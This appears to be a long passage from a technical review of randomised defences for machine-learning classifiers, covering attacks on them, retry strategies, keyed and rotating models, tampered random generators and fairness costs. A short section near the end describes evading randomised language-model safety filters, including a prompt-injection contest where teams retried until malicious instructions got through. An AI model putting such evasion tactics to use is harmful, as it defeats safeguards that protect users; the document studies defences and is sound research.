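Attacking through the shifts removes about a third of the gain against the 100-step attack, leaving about six percentage points. The remaining gain can't come from a hidden draw. It could come from a better classifier, but AutoAttack had already reduced accuracy to 49.78 per cent, lower than any figure for the informed attacker, while ignoring the shifts. An informed version of AutoAttack might reduce it further.

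Lao and colleagues also count the extra time and memory the attack needs as a benefit of the defence. The informed 100-step attack took eight times as long, and on a larger network the memory it needed for one ImageNet-sized photograph rose from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes, which they call impractical on standard hardware. But Habibi and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. An attacker with less memory could also process the shifted copies one at a time and add up their gradients, which would take longer but give the same result.

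Some designers avoid these problems by using noise only in training. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers on a graphics card at reduced voltage, which caused random errors in its arithmetic, and then ran the finished classifiers at normal voltage. These withstood a 100-step gradient attack better than classifiers trained at normal voltage. An ordinary attack is appropriate because the finished classifiers have no noise for EOT to average over, but a test with only one type of attack is still weak evidence of robustness.

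### Protection that survives averaging

A true matching penny gap remains even if the attacker knows the distribution exactly and can search perfectly. Suppose an owner chooses at random among ten linear classifiers whose boundaries lie in ten perpendicular directions from an input, each at a distance of 1. An attacker who knew which classifier was drawn could fool it by moving the input slightly more than 1 towards its boundary. Fooling two at once takes a move of more than √2, or about 1.41, and fooling four takes more than 2. An attacker who can move the input by 2.1 but doesn't know the draw can therefore succeed at most 40 per cent of the time, however many draws the attack averages over.

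EOT may not find even this attack. At the start, the average loss rises equally fast in all ten directions, so the search moves the input the same distance towards every boundary. With a total move of 2.1, it gets only 0.66 of the way to each and fools none of the classifiers. The tester would then report a success rate of zero when the true rate is 40 per cent. The averaged-loss attack on trained mixtures failed in the same way. Anyone testing a mixture should therefore also try attacks that target one member at a time, such as ARC.

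In the slides for a talk on the 2022 paper, Gao calls random preprocessing unpromising and suggests using chance to force attackers to solve problems whose solutions do not transfer, for example by choosing among perpendicular models, separate image patches or different types of data. Whether this produces a gap depends on how the attacker's changes to the image are limited. For example, each of ten classifiers might examine a different patch. If the limit applies to the total change, the attacker has to divide that total among the patches. But if the attacker can change every pixel by up to 8/255, changing all ten patches is as easy as changing one, and the gap disappears.

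## How often to draw, and whether the draw can be predicted

The mixture of ten perpendicular classifiers in the previous section can limit an attacker to a 40 per cent success rate on a single attempt. An attacker who fails can often try again, and whether this helps depends on how often the owner draws a classifier.

With fresh draws, the owner draws again for every decision. If a filter blocks a fraudulent order with probability 0.99, a fraudster who submits the order a hundred times gets it through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. With a fixed draw, the owner draws once and reuses the result. The order then passes either every time or never, so submitting it again achieves nothing.

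A hundred submissions produce one success on average, whether the draw is fixed or made afresh for each submission. With a fixed draw, there is a 1 per cent chance that all hundred succeed and a 99 per cent chance that none do. Someone who needs only one success, such as an attacker trying to get a malicious file into a company's network, is therefore much more likely to succeed against fresh draws.

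But if the draw stays fixed, an attacker has time to discover it by varying the input. If the shop has picked one of 16 thresholds, a fraudster can submit an order that scores between the eighth and the ninth, and the shop's decision shows which half contains the threshold. Each further order halves the remaining possibilities, so four orders identify the threshold. The fraudster can then keep the score of every later order just under it.

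An attacker who varies the input can find a fixed draw easier to beat than fresh draws, even when one success is enough. One input can fool four of the ten perpendicular classifiers. If the owner has fixed the draw, the attacker can target four classifiers, then another four, then the last two, and is certain to succeed by the third attempt. This takes 1.8 attempts on average. With fresh draws, the attacker learns nothing about the next draw from earlier failures, and the average is 2.5.

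### The case against fresh draws

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call the benefit of resubmitting an input the "Nag Factor", a term for the way children keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker sees only the labels and submits the same input repeatedly to get at least one wrong label.

If a randomised classifier makes a fresh draw for each attempt and labels the input correctly with probability p, it withstands N attempts with probability p^N. If the owner instead draws once and keeps the result, the input's label never changes, so the chance of withstanding N attempts is still p. With p = 0.9 for every image, fresh draws withstand ten attempts on about 35 per cent of images, and a fixed draw withstands them on 90 per cent.

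Lucas and colleagues conclude that a randomised classifier is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker. This is true if the attacker repeats the same input, as their model assumes, but it can be false if the attacker varies the input, as the perpendicular classifiers show.

They tested the argument on randomised smoothing, which labels an image by a vote over noisy copies. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided the results into groups of n, each serving as one vote. They used the share of groups with the wrong majority as the chance of an error on a single submission. The deterministic version used the same n noise patterns for every vote. At every group size, including the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues had used, submitting unaltered images repeatedly was enough to reduce the random version's accuracy below that of the deterministic one.

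These errors come from close votes. Suppose there are two labels and the network is right on 60 per cent of an image's noisy copies. A vote over 100 copies has a wrong majority about 1.7 per cent of the time, so a hundred submissions produce at least one wrong label with probability 0.82. With 1,000 copies per vote, a wrong majority is so rare that resubmitting has almost no chance of working. An owner with enough computing power can therefore draw fresh noise for each submission and still resist repeated attempts on all but the closest votes.

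### Three defences with the noise held fixed

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether chance helps against a white-box attacker. A computer calculates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and resetting the seed before each prediction produces the same noise every time. They did this for three defences on CIFAR-10 and attacked both versions with projected gradient descent:

- **Randomised smoothing.** The two versions were equally accurate under attack once each vote included about five copies. Lucas and colleagues attribute the robustness to averaging.
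- **An energy-based model.** This defence adds noise to an image and then adjusts it towards images that are more probable under a model of ordinary photographs. The two versions performed almost identically at all four distances tested.
- **DiffPure.** This diffusion-based purification method classified 67 per cent of attacked images correctly with one noise pattern, 83 per cent when it alternated between two, and 88 per cent with fresh noise. Three patterns did as well as fresh noise.

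Since 67 is about three-quarters of 88, they conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the deterministic removal of noise. They recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible and testing a deterministic version of any defence that uses it.

The figures for DiffPure are doubtful, though, because alternating between two patterns should not help so much. If an attack on either pattern causes errors on 33 per cent of images, an even mixture of the two has an error of at least 16.5 per cent. It can be this low only if no image is wrong under both patterns, before or after the attack. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured DiffPure's clean accuracy at 89 per cent. If the other 11 per cent of images are wrong under either pattern, the mixture's error must be at least 22 per cent, and its accuracy at most 78.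 The reported 83 per cent therefore suggests that the attack missed changes that would have worked. The 88 per cent for fresh noise is almost as high as the clean accuracy, which means the attack in that case had very little effect.

### What later tests of purification found

Liu and colleagues attacked DiffPure using either one random draw per step or the average of ten. DiffPure's accuracy was 69 per cent against the first attack and 56 per cent against the second. They then gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use. A version that adds noise only before the clean-up lost almost all its robustness. A version that also adds noise during the clean-up lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew both sets of random numbers. Earlier researchers had attributed the protection mainly to the initial noise washing out the attacker's changes, but these results suggest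 that much of it came from the attacker not knowing the draw.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found the same result on two sets of photographs. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack.

| Images | One draw per step | Average of several draws | Attacker knows the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

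These results contradict Lucas and colleagues' conclusion about DiffPure. They measured 67 per cent with fixed noise, but they used a different attack and a different implementation, so their figure is not directly comparable with 23.7 per cent. Still, a weak attack can only make a defence look better than it is, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

Yuezhang and Wei call the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the noise genuine robustness, and they attribute the rest to randomness that misleads the attacker's search. This attribution is probably too harsh, because a classifier with a real matching penny gap would also lose accuracy when the attacker learned the draw. Their measurements suggest that such a gap may exist. Image changes designed for one noise pattern had a correlation of only 0.08 with those designed for another, much like attacks on perpendicular classifiers.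 When they tested these changes on a different pattern, the CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 77.4 per cent of images correctly.

Nobody knows how much of the difference between 59.3 and 23.7 per cent would remain under a better attack on the average. Yuezhang and Wei cite two evaluations in which DiffPure's accuracy was about 46 per cent, compared with the 70.64 per cent its designers reported.

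Secret noise also fails if a single change works for nearly every draw. *TARO* (2026) reports that a variant of DiffPure fell to 0.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the DiffBreak attack, which makes smooth changes that resemble natural variation in photographs. The diffusion model therefore has difficulty removing them. The changes can exceed the usual per-pixel limit, so the result applies to a different kind of attacker.

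### Making each attempt costly

An owner can keep fresh draws if each attempt costs the attacker enough. Suppose a fraudster gains x when an order passes and pays c for every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If the filter blocks the order with probability q, the next attempt is worth

(1 − q)·x − c.

This value is the same after a hundred failures as at the start. As with the deterrence formula for random thresholds, the fraudster stays away only if the value is zero or less. With q = 0.99 and x = $500, each attempt must cost at least $5 to deter the fraudster. If an attempt costs $1, the fraudster keeps trying and spends $100 on average for each order that passes.

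Free new accounts undermine this remedy, as they do bans, and also defeat limits on the number of attempts. If each account is limited to three attempts at the order in the opening example, someone with one account has a 0.03 probability of succeeding at least once, but someone with a hundred accounts has 300 attempts and a probability of 0.95.

Charges and limits on resubmission also affect honest customers. If a random filter has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking an honest order on each draw, a customer who can resubmit once has only a 1 per cent chance of being blocked both times. If the owner bans resubmission to stop fraudsters, the honest customer's chance of being blocked stays at 10 per cent.

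### Computing the draw from the input

An owner can also compute the draw from the input and a secret key. An online shop, for example, could use a function that combines the details of an order with the key to produce a number that looks random to anyone without the key. An attacker gains nothing by repeating an order, because the number stays the same, and learning the threshold for one order doesn't help them predict the threshold for another, because the numbers are unrelated. This seems to avoid the weaknesses of both fresh and fixed draws.

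*ADS-C* (2026) describes a defence against people who copy a classifier by training their own models on its answers. The defence alters some of the answers, and the random part of the method uses a fixed seed for each input because someone could average out noise that changed with every query. A drawback is that any input whose label is changed gets the wrong answer every time.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) advises against random draws for a similar reason. The defence misleads query attackers by returning one of two altered scores. If it chose between them at random, an attacker could repeat the same input until both appeared, which would take only a few queries on average. The paper's theory uses the random version, but the paper recommends making the choice depend on the original score.

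These designs make exact repetition useless, but the attacker can still change a detail that does not matter. If a fraudster adds a one-cent item to an order, the function produces a new number. A hundred such variations are equivalent to a hundred fresh draws, so the fraudster again has a 63 per cent chance of success.

*When the signal is in the noise* (2018) demonstrates this weakness in Diffix, a system that answers statistical questions about a private database. Diffix added "sticky" noise that depended on the question, so asking the same question twice gave the same answer. But some differently worded questions with the same meaning received independent noise, so people could average the answers to reduce it. The noise also depended on which records a question covered, so it leaked information about those records.

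The shop could round the details before computing the number, so that orders within a few dollars of each other share a draw. The fraudster would then have to make a bigger change to an order to get a new draw. But coarser rounding makes more orders share a draw, so the threshold is easier to find and exploit.

### Classifiers with a secret key

In cryptography, a method can be public as long as the key is secret. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) applies this idea to classifiers by transforming each input according to a secret key before a neural network sees it. Each classifier, such as the one in each self-driving car, would have its own key. An attack on one car should then be harder to reuse against another, but each key requires training a separate network. According to the paper, keeping the key secret may be difficult.

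Replacing a leaked key can also be slow. In the defence described in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the owner has to retrain the model to change the key. The paper also notes that an adversary may be able to guess or estimate the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed attacks can bypass an earlier secret-key defence, and proposes a replacement with several keyed components.

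A classifier that always uses the same key is deterministic, even if the key stays secret. Query attacks that use only the classifier's outputs can therefore still succeed.

### Rotating the models

A moving target defence changes the model from time to time because, as *Morphence-2.0* (2022) explains, an input that fools a fixed model once will always fool it.

Changing the model more often gives an attacker less time to exploit what they have learned. Suppose a fraudster needs four orders to find which of 16 thresholds is in use. If the shop draws a new threshold after every 100 of the fraudster's orders, the fraudster has 96 left in which to exploit the current one, compared with six if the shop draws after every ten.

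But each change also gives another chance to an attacker who has failed, so rotation slows such an attacker down but doesn't stop them. If an input has a 1 per cent chance of passing and the owner draws a new model every day, someone who submits it once a day for a year has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The models also need different weaknesses. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that an earlier design chose among only three to six models, so one image might fool them all.

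In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four such defences alongside ordinary ensembles and a single hardened network. They used two collections of Android apps (DREBIN and AndroZoo) and one of Windows programs (SLEIPNIR). They ran query attacks as well as transfer attacks, which use malware altered to fool the attacker's own models. The attackers saw only the predicted labels and did not know that the detector might change. The table shows evasion rates in per cent.

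| Collection | Transfer attack, average | Transfer attack, highest | Query attack, average | Query attack, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 56 | 96.3 | 72 | 99 |
| AndroZoo | 50.3 | 96.1 | 90.3 | 100 |
| SLEIPNIR | 12.9 | 42.3 | 69 | 91 |

The Windows rates are lower partly because the researchers could add features to those files but not remove any. They mainly checked that the changes were plausible in terms of the features the detectors use, and building working malware with the same features might be harder.

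Some of the defences hardly varied. DeepMTD gave almost constant answers because it generates new models only when the system has been idle. MTDeep was meant to mix several models, but its optimiser always put all the probability on one. Morphence changed its models after a certain number of queries, and Rashid and Such estimated this number from outside the system. An attacker who knows the number can finish the attack before the models change.

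StratDef, which Rashid and Such designed themselves, resisted transfer attacks best overall. Its answers varied, but often not enough to stop an attacker from reusing a successful file. In the transfer tests, a file that had evaded StratDef once did so again on 95 per cent of further attempts with DREBIN, 65 per cent with AndroZoo and 53 per cent with SLEIPNIR, compared with 100 per cent for the other moving defences. StratDef and Morphence both remained vulnerable to query attacks, especially when the attacker had access to the training data.

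A deterministic ensemble with a veto was also among the hardest to evade, but it wrongly flagged many harmless files. The comparison therefore shows that switching between diverse models has some benefit, but not that switching is the only way to get it.

Rashid and Such recommend combining different kinds of model, such as neural networks and random forests, so that they share fewer weaknesses. They also recommend changing models at random or by time, not in response to users' queries, and assuming that attackers will discover the settings. They suggest monitoring queries for signs of an attack, because none of the defences could detect one in progress.

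### Seeds, keys and weak generators

All these methods lose some or all of their protection if an attacker can predict the draw. Suppose the shop draws a fresh limit between 0.10 and 0.18 for every order. An order that scores 0.17 normally passes one time in eight. A fraudster who can predict the limits submits it only when the next limit is high enough, so it always passes. Predicting the draw also removes a mixture's matching penny gap. In the four-point example, this raises the adversarial risk from ¼ to ⅓, which is the risk of either line alone.

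Most software uses a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a sequence of numbers from a seed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, explain that the same seed produces the same sequence, which is useful for repeating experiments. But if the owner leaves a known seed in a working system, an attacker may be able to calculate every draw. Liu and colleagues point out that a known seed makes their attack with known noise realistic. An attacker may also be able to calculate the draws if the owner computes them from a key and that key leaks.

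Some generators also let an observer work out later numbers from earlier ones. Cryptographic generators are designed to prevent this, but they take more computation. Dahiya and colleagues note that PyTorch, a machine learning library, uses a generator based on a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed. They argue that many machine learning applications draw so many numbers that the precautions usual in cryptography would take too much computation. This concern is reasonable for smoothing, which may need 100,000 noisy copies of one image. A shop that draws one threshold per order needs very few random numbers and has little reason to use a weak generator.

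A generator can also contain a backdoor. In the early 2000s, the US National Security Agency pushed for a generator called Dual EC to be included in an official standard. Researchers soon suspected a backdoor, but the security company RSA still made Dual EC the default in one of its cryptographic libraries. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed that the agency had a programme to weaken encryption standards.

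### Certificates when the noise is known or false

Randomised smoothing labels an input by a vote over copies with random noise added, and uses that randomness to prove how far an attacker must move the input to change its label. Lucas and colleagues explain that the usual proof no longer applies if the owner reuses a fixed seed that the attacker knows. The attacker can then look for a change that works against those particular noise patterns. In their tests, however, such an attacker did no better than one facing fresh noise once the vote included at least five copies.

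*Distributional Adversarial Loss* gives a different kind of guarantee for noise that the owner fixes in advance, but it may require many copies. Suppose that, for every permitted change to an image, at least 60 per cent of all possible noisy copies receive the right label. A standard bound then shows that, for any one change, a vote over t fixed copies has a wrong majority with probability at most e^(−0.02t). About 350 copies reduce this probability to 0.1 per cent. The owner needs about 1,040 to keep the probability of a wrong majority on any of a million changes that low. If the attacker can set each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image to any of 17 levels, the same calculation requires about 436,000 copies. Far fewer might still be safe, but the owner could not prove it with this bound.

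Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who tampers with the random number generator. The smoothing formula assumes noise that follows a bell curve. If the noise has a different distribution, the classifier may appear more stable than it is, and the certificate will then overstate its robustness. The researchers altered the generator in NumPy, a standard Python library, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

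The strongest version of the attack inflated the certified radius by at least half for 28 per cent of the images whose label did not change, and more than doubled it for 18 per cent. In one extreme case it inflated the radius 81-fold. Classification accuracy changed too little for an owner to notice the tampering. Such errors matter because attacks soon begin to succeed beyond the true radius. Cohen and colleagues had found on ImageNet that attacks limited to 1.5 times the radius succeeded 17 per cent of the time, and those limited to twice the radius 53 per cent. Tampering can also shrink the radius, so the owner wastes computation or distrusts a sound result.

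Dahiya and colleagues report that the altered generators can pass NIST's standard tests of randomness if the samples are short enough. With million-bit samples, three of the tests detected every altered version. NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 98 per cent of runs, but the two versions hardest to detect passed between 23 and 81 per cent, depending on the test. However, NIST allows samples as short as 100 bits for these tests, and the pass rates fell significantly only above 100,000 bits.

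Checking the finished noise is not fully reliable. A test of 5,000 values from one altered generator found no significant departure from a bell curve at the 1 per cent level. Dahiya and colleagues recommend longer samples and several tests of the distribution the application uses. They also recommend checking the generator's design and code, because some bad generators pass statistical tests and some good ones fail them. The full NIST tests take hours, so the researchers suggest owners may need separate tests to detect tampering while a system is in use.

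### Filters for language models

Some safeguards for language models are also randomised, such as filters that hide or replace random parts of a prompt before checking it for harmful requests. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a strong white-box attack reduced the robustness of most of the deterministic defences it tested to nearly zero. Randomised detectors still showed more than 60 per cent robustness, but the researchers consider this a very loose estimate because randomness can make an attack miss inputs that would work. As with purification, a failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the filter is robust. The researchers recommend adding certificates, which guarantee a minimum level of robustness.

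A persistent attacker can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest to get malicious instructions past safeguards, successful teams needed on average between 89 and 506 submissions before one worked, depending on the detector. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that, in its model of a language-model service, retries remove a defence's advantage unless the service can link a user's attempts or make further attempts costly.

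## What randomness costs in accuracy and equal treatment

Most people subject to a randomised filter are not trying to game it, but their results also depend on chance. The filter may make more mistakes about them and give different answers to two people with identical features.

### Why chance cannot improve clean accuracy

A mixture's clean error (the share of wrong decisions when nobody manipulates the inputs) is the weighted average of its members' clean errors, so it is never lower than the best member's. For example, if a shop uses a filter with a 4 per cent clean error for 80 per cent of orders and one with a 9 per cent clean error for the rest, its overall clean error is 5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if it used the first filter for every order.

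The same is true of any other way of randomising the decision. Suppose a share η of the orders with certain features are honest, and the filter accepts such orders with probability q. Its error on them is

(1 − q)·η + q·(1 − η).

The error changes linearly with q, so it is lowest when q is either 0 or 1. If 70 per cent of the orders are honest, accepting every order gives an error of 30 per cent, while accepting a random 70 per cent of orders gives 42 per cent.

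### When the trade pays

An owner who randomises risks this loss in the hope of making fewer errors on manipulated inputs. Let L be the increase in clean error and G the reduction in error under attack. If attackers send a share a of all inputs, randomising adds (1 − a)·L to the overall error and subtracts a·G. The overall error therefore falls when

a > L / (L + G).

Suppose randomising raises the clean error from 5 to 7 per cent and lowers the error under attack from 60 to 45 per cent. Randomising then reduces the overall error only if more than 2/17 of orders, or about 12 per cent, are attacks. If 20 per cent of orders are attacks, the overall error falls from 16 to 14.6 per cent. If only 5 per cent are attacks, it rises from 7.75 to 8.9 per cent.

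Few shops receive that much fraud, but a missed fraud usually costs more than a mistake about an honest order. If it costs k times as much, the break-even share is L / (L + k·G). With k = 10, the share falls from 12 to 1.3 per cent.

The formula assumes that randomising does not change the number of attacks, which is often false. With 900 honest orders and 100 fraudulent ones, attacks make up 10 per cent of orders, slightly below break-even. The deterministic filter makes 45 errors on honest orders and lets 60 frauds through, for a total of 105 errors. The randomised filter makes 63 errors on honest orders and lets 45 frauds through, for a total of 108. But if randomising deters 40 of the 100 fraudsters, only 27 frauds get through, and the total falls to 90.

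Retries have the opposite effect. If each fraudster resubmits the same order until it passes, and each fresh draw lets it through with probability 0.45, all 100 frauds succeed after about 222 attempts, and the total rises to 163 errors. The deterministic filter would have stopped the same 40 frauds every time. Attacks now make up about 20 per cent of submissions, so an owner who applied the formula to these figures would wrongly conclude that randomising reduces errors. Counting successful frauds instead of attempts avoids this mistake. The randomised filter makes 18 more errors on honest orders, so it reduces total errors only if it prevents more than 18 frauds.

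If randomness deters most attackers, few attacks reach the filter, and the owner may also wrongly conclude that the randomness is unnecessary. The owner needs to estimate how many attacks would come without it, for example from records that predate it.

### Measured trade-offs

In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) modified a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. During training, they discouraged the trees from all relying on the same few features. For each new case, only a random selection of the trees voted. Simulated attackers probed the classifier with 50 malicious examples to learn which features mattered, then changed those features one at a time to values typical of harmless cases.

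With up to four changes, the attackers got 64 per cent of spam emails past an ordinary random forest and 35 per cent past the randomised one. With up to three changes to network intrusion records, randomisation cut their success rate from 95 to 55 per cent.

Yang and Chen report that the detection rate without manipulation stayed close to the ordinary forest's, and that false alarms stayed below 10 per cent for every method. That limit is too loose to show whether the gain in detection outweighed any added false alarms. With a gain of 29 percentage points on spam, one extra point of false alarms would put the break-even share at about 3 per cent, and eight extra points would put it at about 22 per cent. Some of the gain came from the changes to training. On the intrusion data, attackers who could make unlimited changes needed about as many changes against a version without the random draw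 as against the randomised one.

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, measured the effect of random selection separately. They trained ten classifiers on different sets of features and let about a third of them, chosen at random, decide each case. Clean accuracy was 96.5 per cent with or without random selection, while the attack succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time with it and 35.6 per cent without it. The attack always succeeded against a single standard classifier, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the design.

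The three-point gain has no apparent downside and comes from 600 artificial data points, only half of them in the malicious class. If each figure is from a single run, the standard error of the difference is about four points, so the random draw may have had no effect.

Dashtbani and colleagues give figures for several kinds of randomness on the same network, a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results of applying the break-even formula to these figures, using the success rate of the Square attack as the error under attack. The attack always succeeded against the undefended network.

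| Randomness in | Added clean error (points) | Reduction in attack success (points) | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, less noise | 0.9 | 14.1 | 6.0% |
| Input, more noise | 2.1 | 24.6 | 7.9% |
| Features | 0.2 | 22.5 | 0.9% |
| Scores, added noise | 2.2 | 12.2 | 15.3% |
| Scores, random scaling from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40.5 | 0% |

Random scaling never changes the label, so it has no loss of accuracy to make up for. It does disadvantage users who rely on the scores, and Dashtbani and colleagues give medical decisions as an example.

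These shares apply only to attackers who do not average repeated answers. In another test, Dashtbani and colleagues ran the Square attack on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 1,000 steps. Against the larger amount of input noise, the attack succeeded 57 per cent of the time without averaging and 74 per cent when the attacker averaged ten answers at each input. The noise added 3.4 points to the clean error. If the attack would always succeed without a defence, averaging therefore raises the break-even share from about 7 to about 12 per cent.

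Measuring G against the wrong threat can make a defence look much better than it is. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), smoothing lowered a malware detector's accuracy on clean files from 98.70 to 98.33 per cent, but raised it from 65.54 to 94.76 per cent on files with 40 per cent noise. By the formula, smoothing would improve overall accuracy if just over 1 per cent of files were this noisy. But attackers choose their changes to evade the detector, so the gain against a real attack could be much smaller than the gain against random noise.

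*EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for malicious Windows programs, found that supposedly robust methods did little against attackers who inserted content from harmless programs. It identified randomisation and majority voting as the methods' weakness. Each vote uses only part of the file, and that part may contain the inserted content. If G is close to zero against such attackers, even a small loss of clean accuracy is not worthwhile.

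### The case against lotteries

Suppose a lender accepts each applicant who has a certain set of features independently with probability q. Two such applicants then get different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18 per cent when q is 0.9 and 50 per cent when q is 0.5. Braverman and Garg note that such a rule would be unacceptable if the law required identical applicants to be treated identically.

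Even without that requirement, a lender may have to explain its decisions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. The lender can explain why an applicant had only a 0.5 chance of approval, but the same reasons apply to the identical applicant it accepted. The outcomes differ only because of the random draw, and knowing that doesn't help the rejected applicant work out what to improve.

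The moral objection is strongest when the owner could have accepted both people. A school with one place left and two equally suitable applicants has to reject one of them, and a lottery gives them equal chances. A bank that can afford to lend to both rejects one only to discourage other people from manipulating their features, so an honest applicant is refused a loan because of somebody else's behaviour. Losing a loan, job or university place may also affect the applicant for years, and they may never get a second draw.

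Defenders of lotteries can reply that people with identical features are treated identically, because they have the same chance. Chance also affects decisions that look deterministic, for example when an applicant has a bad day in an admissions test. If every lender uses the same fixed rule, someone just below the threshold can't borrow anywhere. If ten lenders instead each accept this person independently with probability 0.5, the chance that all ten refuse is about 0.1 per cent. But independent draws give the same help to people who manipulate their features.

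How much these arguments matter depends on the stakes. A system's owner can avoid most of the moral objection by using chance only to decide whom to check, for instance by asking randomly selected loan applicants for extra documents. Identical applicants then differ in how much paperwork they do, but the lender uses the evidence to decide who gets the loan.

### Why a fixed threshold can also be unfair

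Zuo and Khalili argue in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that fixed thresholds are themselves unfair. They use a standard definition of individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment. If F(x) is 1 when a person with features x is accepted and 0 otherwise, the rule is fair when

|E[F(x₁)] − E[F(x₂)]| ≤ M·‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of people. Here E averages over the random draw, ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the distance between the two people's features, and M is a constant that says how fast the chance of acceptance may change. Zuo and Khalili apply the same condition to the amount that people spend on changing their features.

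Suppose the only feature is a credit score, the threshold is 60, and raising the score by one point costs a tenth of the value of acceptance. Nobody will raise their score by more than ten points. An applicant at 50.01 raises it to 60 and is accepted, after spending almost as much as acceptance is worth. An applicant at 49.99 spends nothing and is rejected. The two starting scores can be as close together as we like, so a fixed threshold violates both conditions for every M. Zuo and Khalili prove this for any number of features, provided that a change in features always changes the score at some minimum rate.

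Manipulation creates the jump in spending, but the same jump in outcomes would occur at 60 instead of 50 if nobody could change their score.

Their remedy is to draw the threshold from a distribution that limits the probability of any narrow range. In the example, M = 0.05 per point means the probability density can't exceed 0.05, so the thresholds have to cover at least 20 points. If the lender draws them uniformly between 50 and 70, an applicant at 49 succeeds when the threshold is 59 or lower, which has probability 0.45. An applicant at 51 succeeds with probability 0.55. Each spends about a quarter of the value of acceptance on average. A similar limit on the density guarantees fairness in spending.

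In this model, people see the drawn threshold before they respond, so the randomness does not deter manipulation. The rule's error is the average of its thresholds' errors, so the best fixed threshold is always at least as accurate. To find the most accurate fair distribution, Zuo and Khalili divide the range of thresholds into small intervals and use a linear programme to choose the probability of each. The solution gives the intervals with the lowest error the maximum allowed probability until the total reaches 1.

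They tested the method on 5,000 simulated credit applicants and 18,692 law students. The table gives the F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) and the largest difference in the chance of acceptance between any two people, per unit of distance between them.

| Data | Rule | F1 score | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Fixed threshold | 0.986 | 4.42 |
| Credit | Random, density at most 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.10 |
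| Law students | Fixed threshold | 0.680 | 3.16 |
| Law students | Random, density at most 1 | 0.587 | 0.56 |
| Law students | Random, density at most 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.18 |

Fairness reduced accuracy only slightly on the credit data, but that test involved hardly any manipulation. Raising a score by more than 0.1 points wasn't worthwhile even if it guaranteed acceptance, while the random thresholds, with a density of at most 0.1, were spread over at least ten points. The loss of accuracy was large on the law students' data, where people could profitably raise their scores much further relative to the range of thresholds.

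Treating similar individuals alike also did not reliably narrow the gap between racial groups. Among law students who passed the bar exam, the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions was 0.35 with the fixed threshold, 0.43 with the looser limit and 0.31 with the stricter one. Zuo and Khalili's method can also limit the difference in acceptance rates between groups, but it then uses a separate distribution of thresholds for each group, which could itself be unlawful in lending.

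Their result concerns average outcomes, so it does not answer the original objection. Under a fixed threshold, two applicants who both score 50 always get the same answer. Under the random rule, each has a 0.5 chance of acceptance, and separate draws will often give them different answers. The owner has to choose between a sharp boundary, which treats some nearly identical people differently, and a gradual one, which sometimes does so even when people are identical.

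A lender could partly avoid this choice by drawing one threshold at random for each round of applications and announcing it. Identical applicants in the same round would then get the same answer, and the average over rounds would still satisfy the fairness condition. But each round would still have a sharp boundary, and the method doesn't work when the defence depends on keeping the draw secret.

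### Recording the draw

A random decision is harder to check than a deterministic one, because running the classifier again may give a different answer. The owner can solve this by recording the applicant's features, the model version, the acceptance probability and the random number. Suppose the rule accepts an applicant when a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls below the acceptance probability. If the record shows a probability of 0.7 and a number of 0.82, a reviewer can confirm that the rule required rejection.

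A record alone does not stop a dishonest employee from repeating the draw and keeping only the result they want. An applicant with a 30 per cent chance of passing one draw has a 76 per cent chance of passing at least one of four. To prevent this, the owner can compute each number from a secret key and the application's serial number, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the key before applications open. After the round, the owner publishes the key so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint and applicants can recompute their own numbers. The owner should use a new key for the next round, since an attacker who knows the key can predict the draws.

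Auditors can also look for patterns across many decisions. If 1,000 applicants each have an acceptance probability of 0.7, about 700 should be accepted, and the total should fall between 671 and 729 about 95 per cent of the time. A total of 650 would be strong evidence of a fault or interference. Auditors should repeat the check for each group of applicants, because the system's owner could otherwise blame chance for discrimination.

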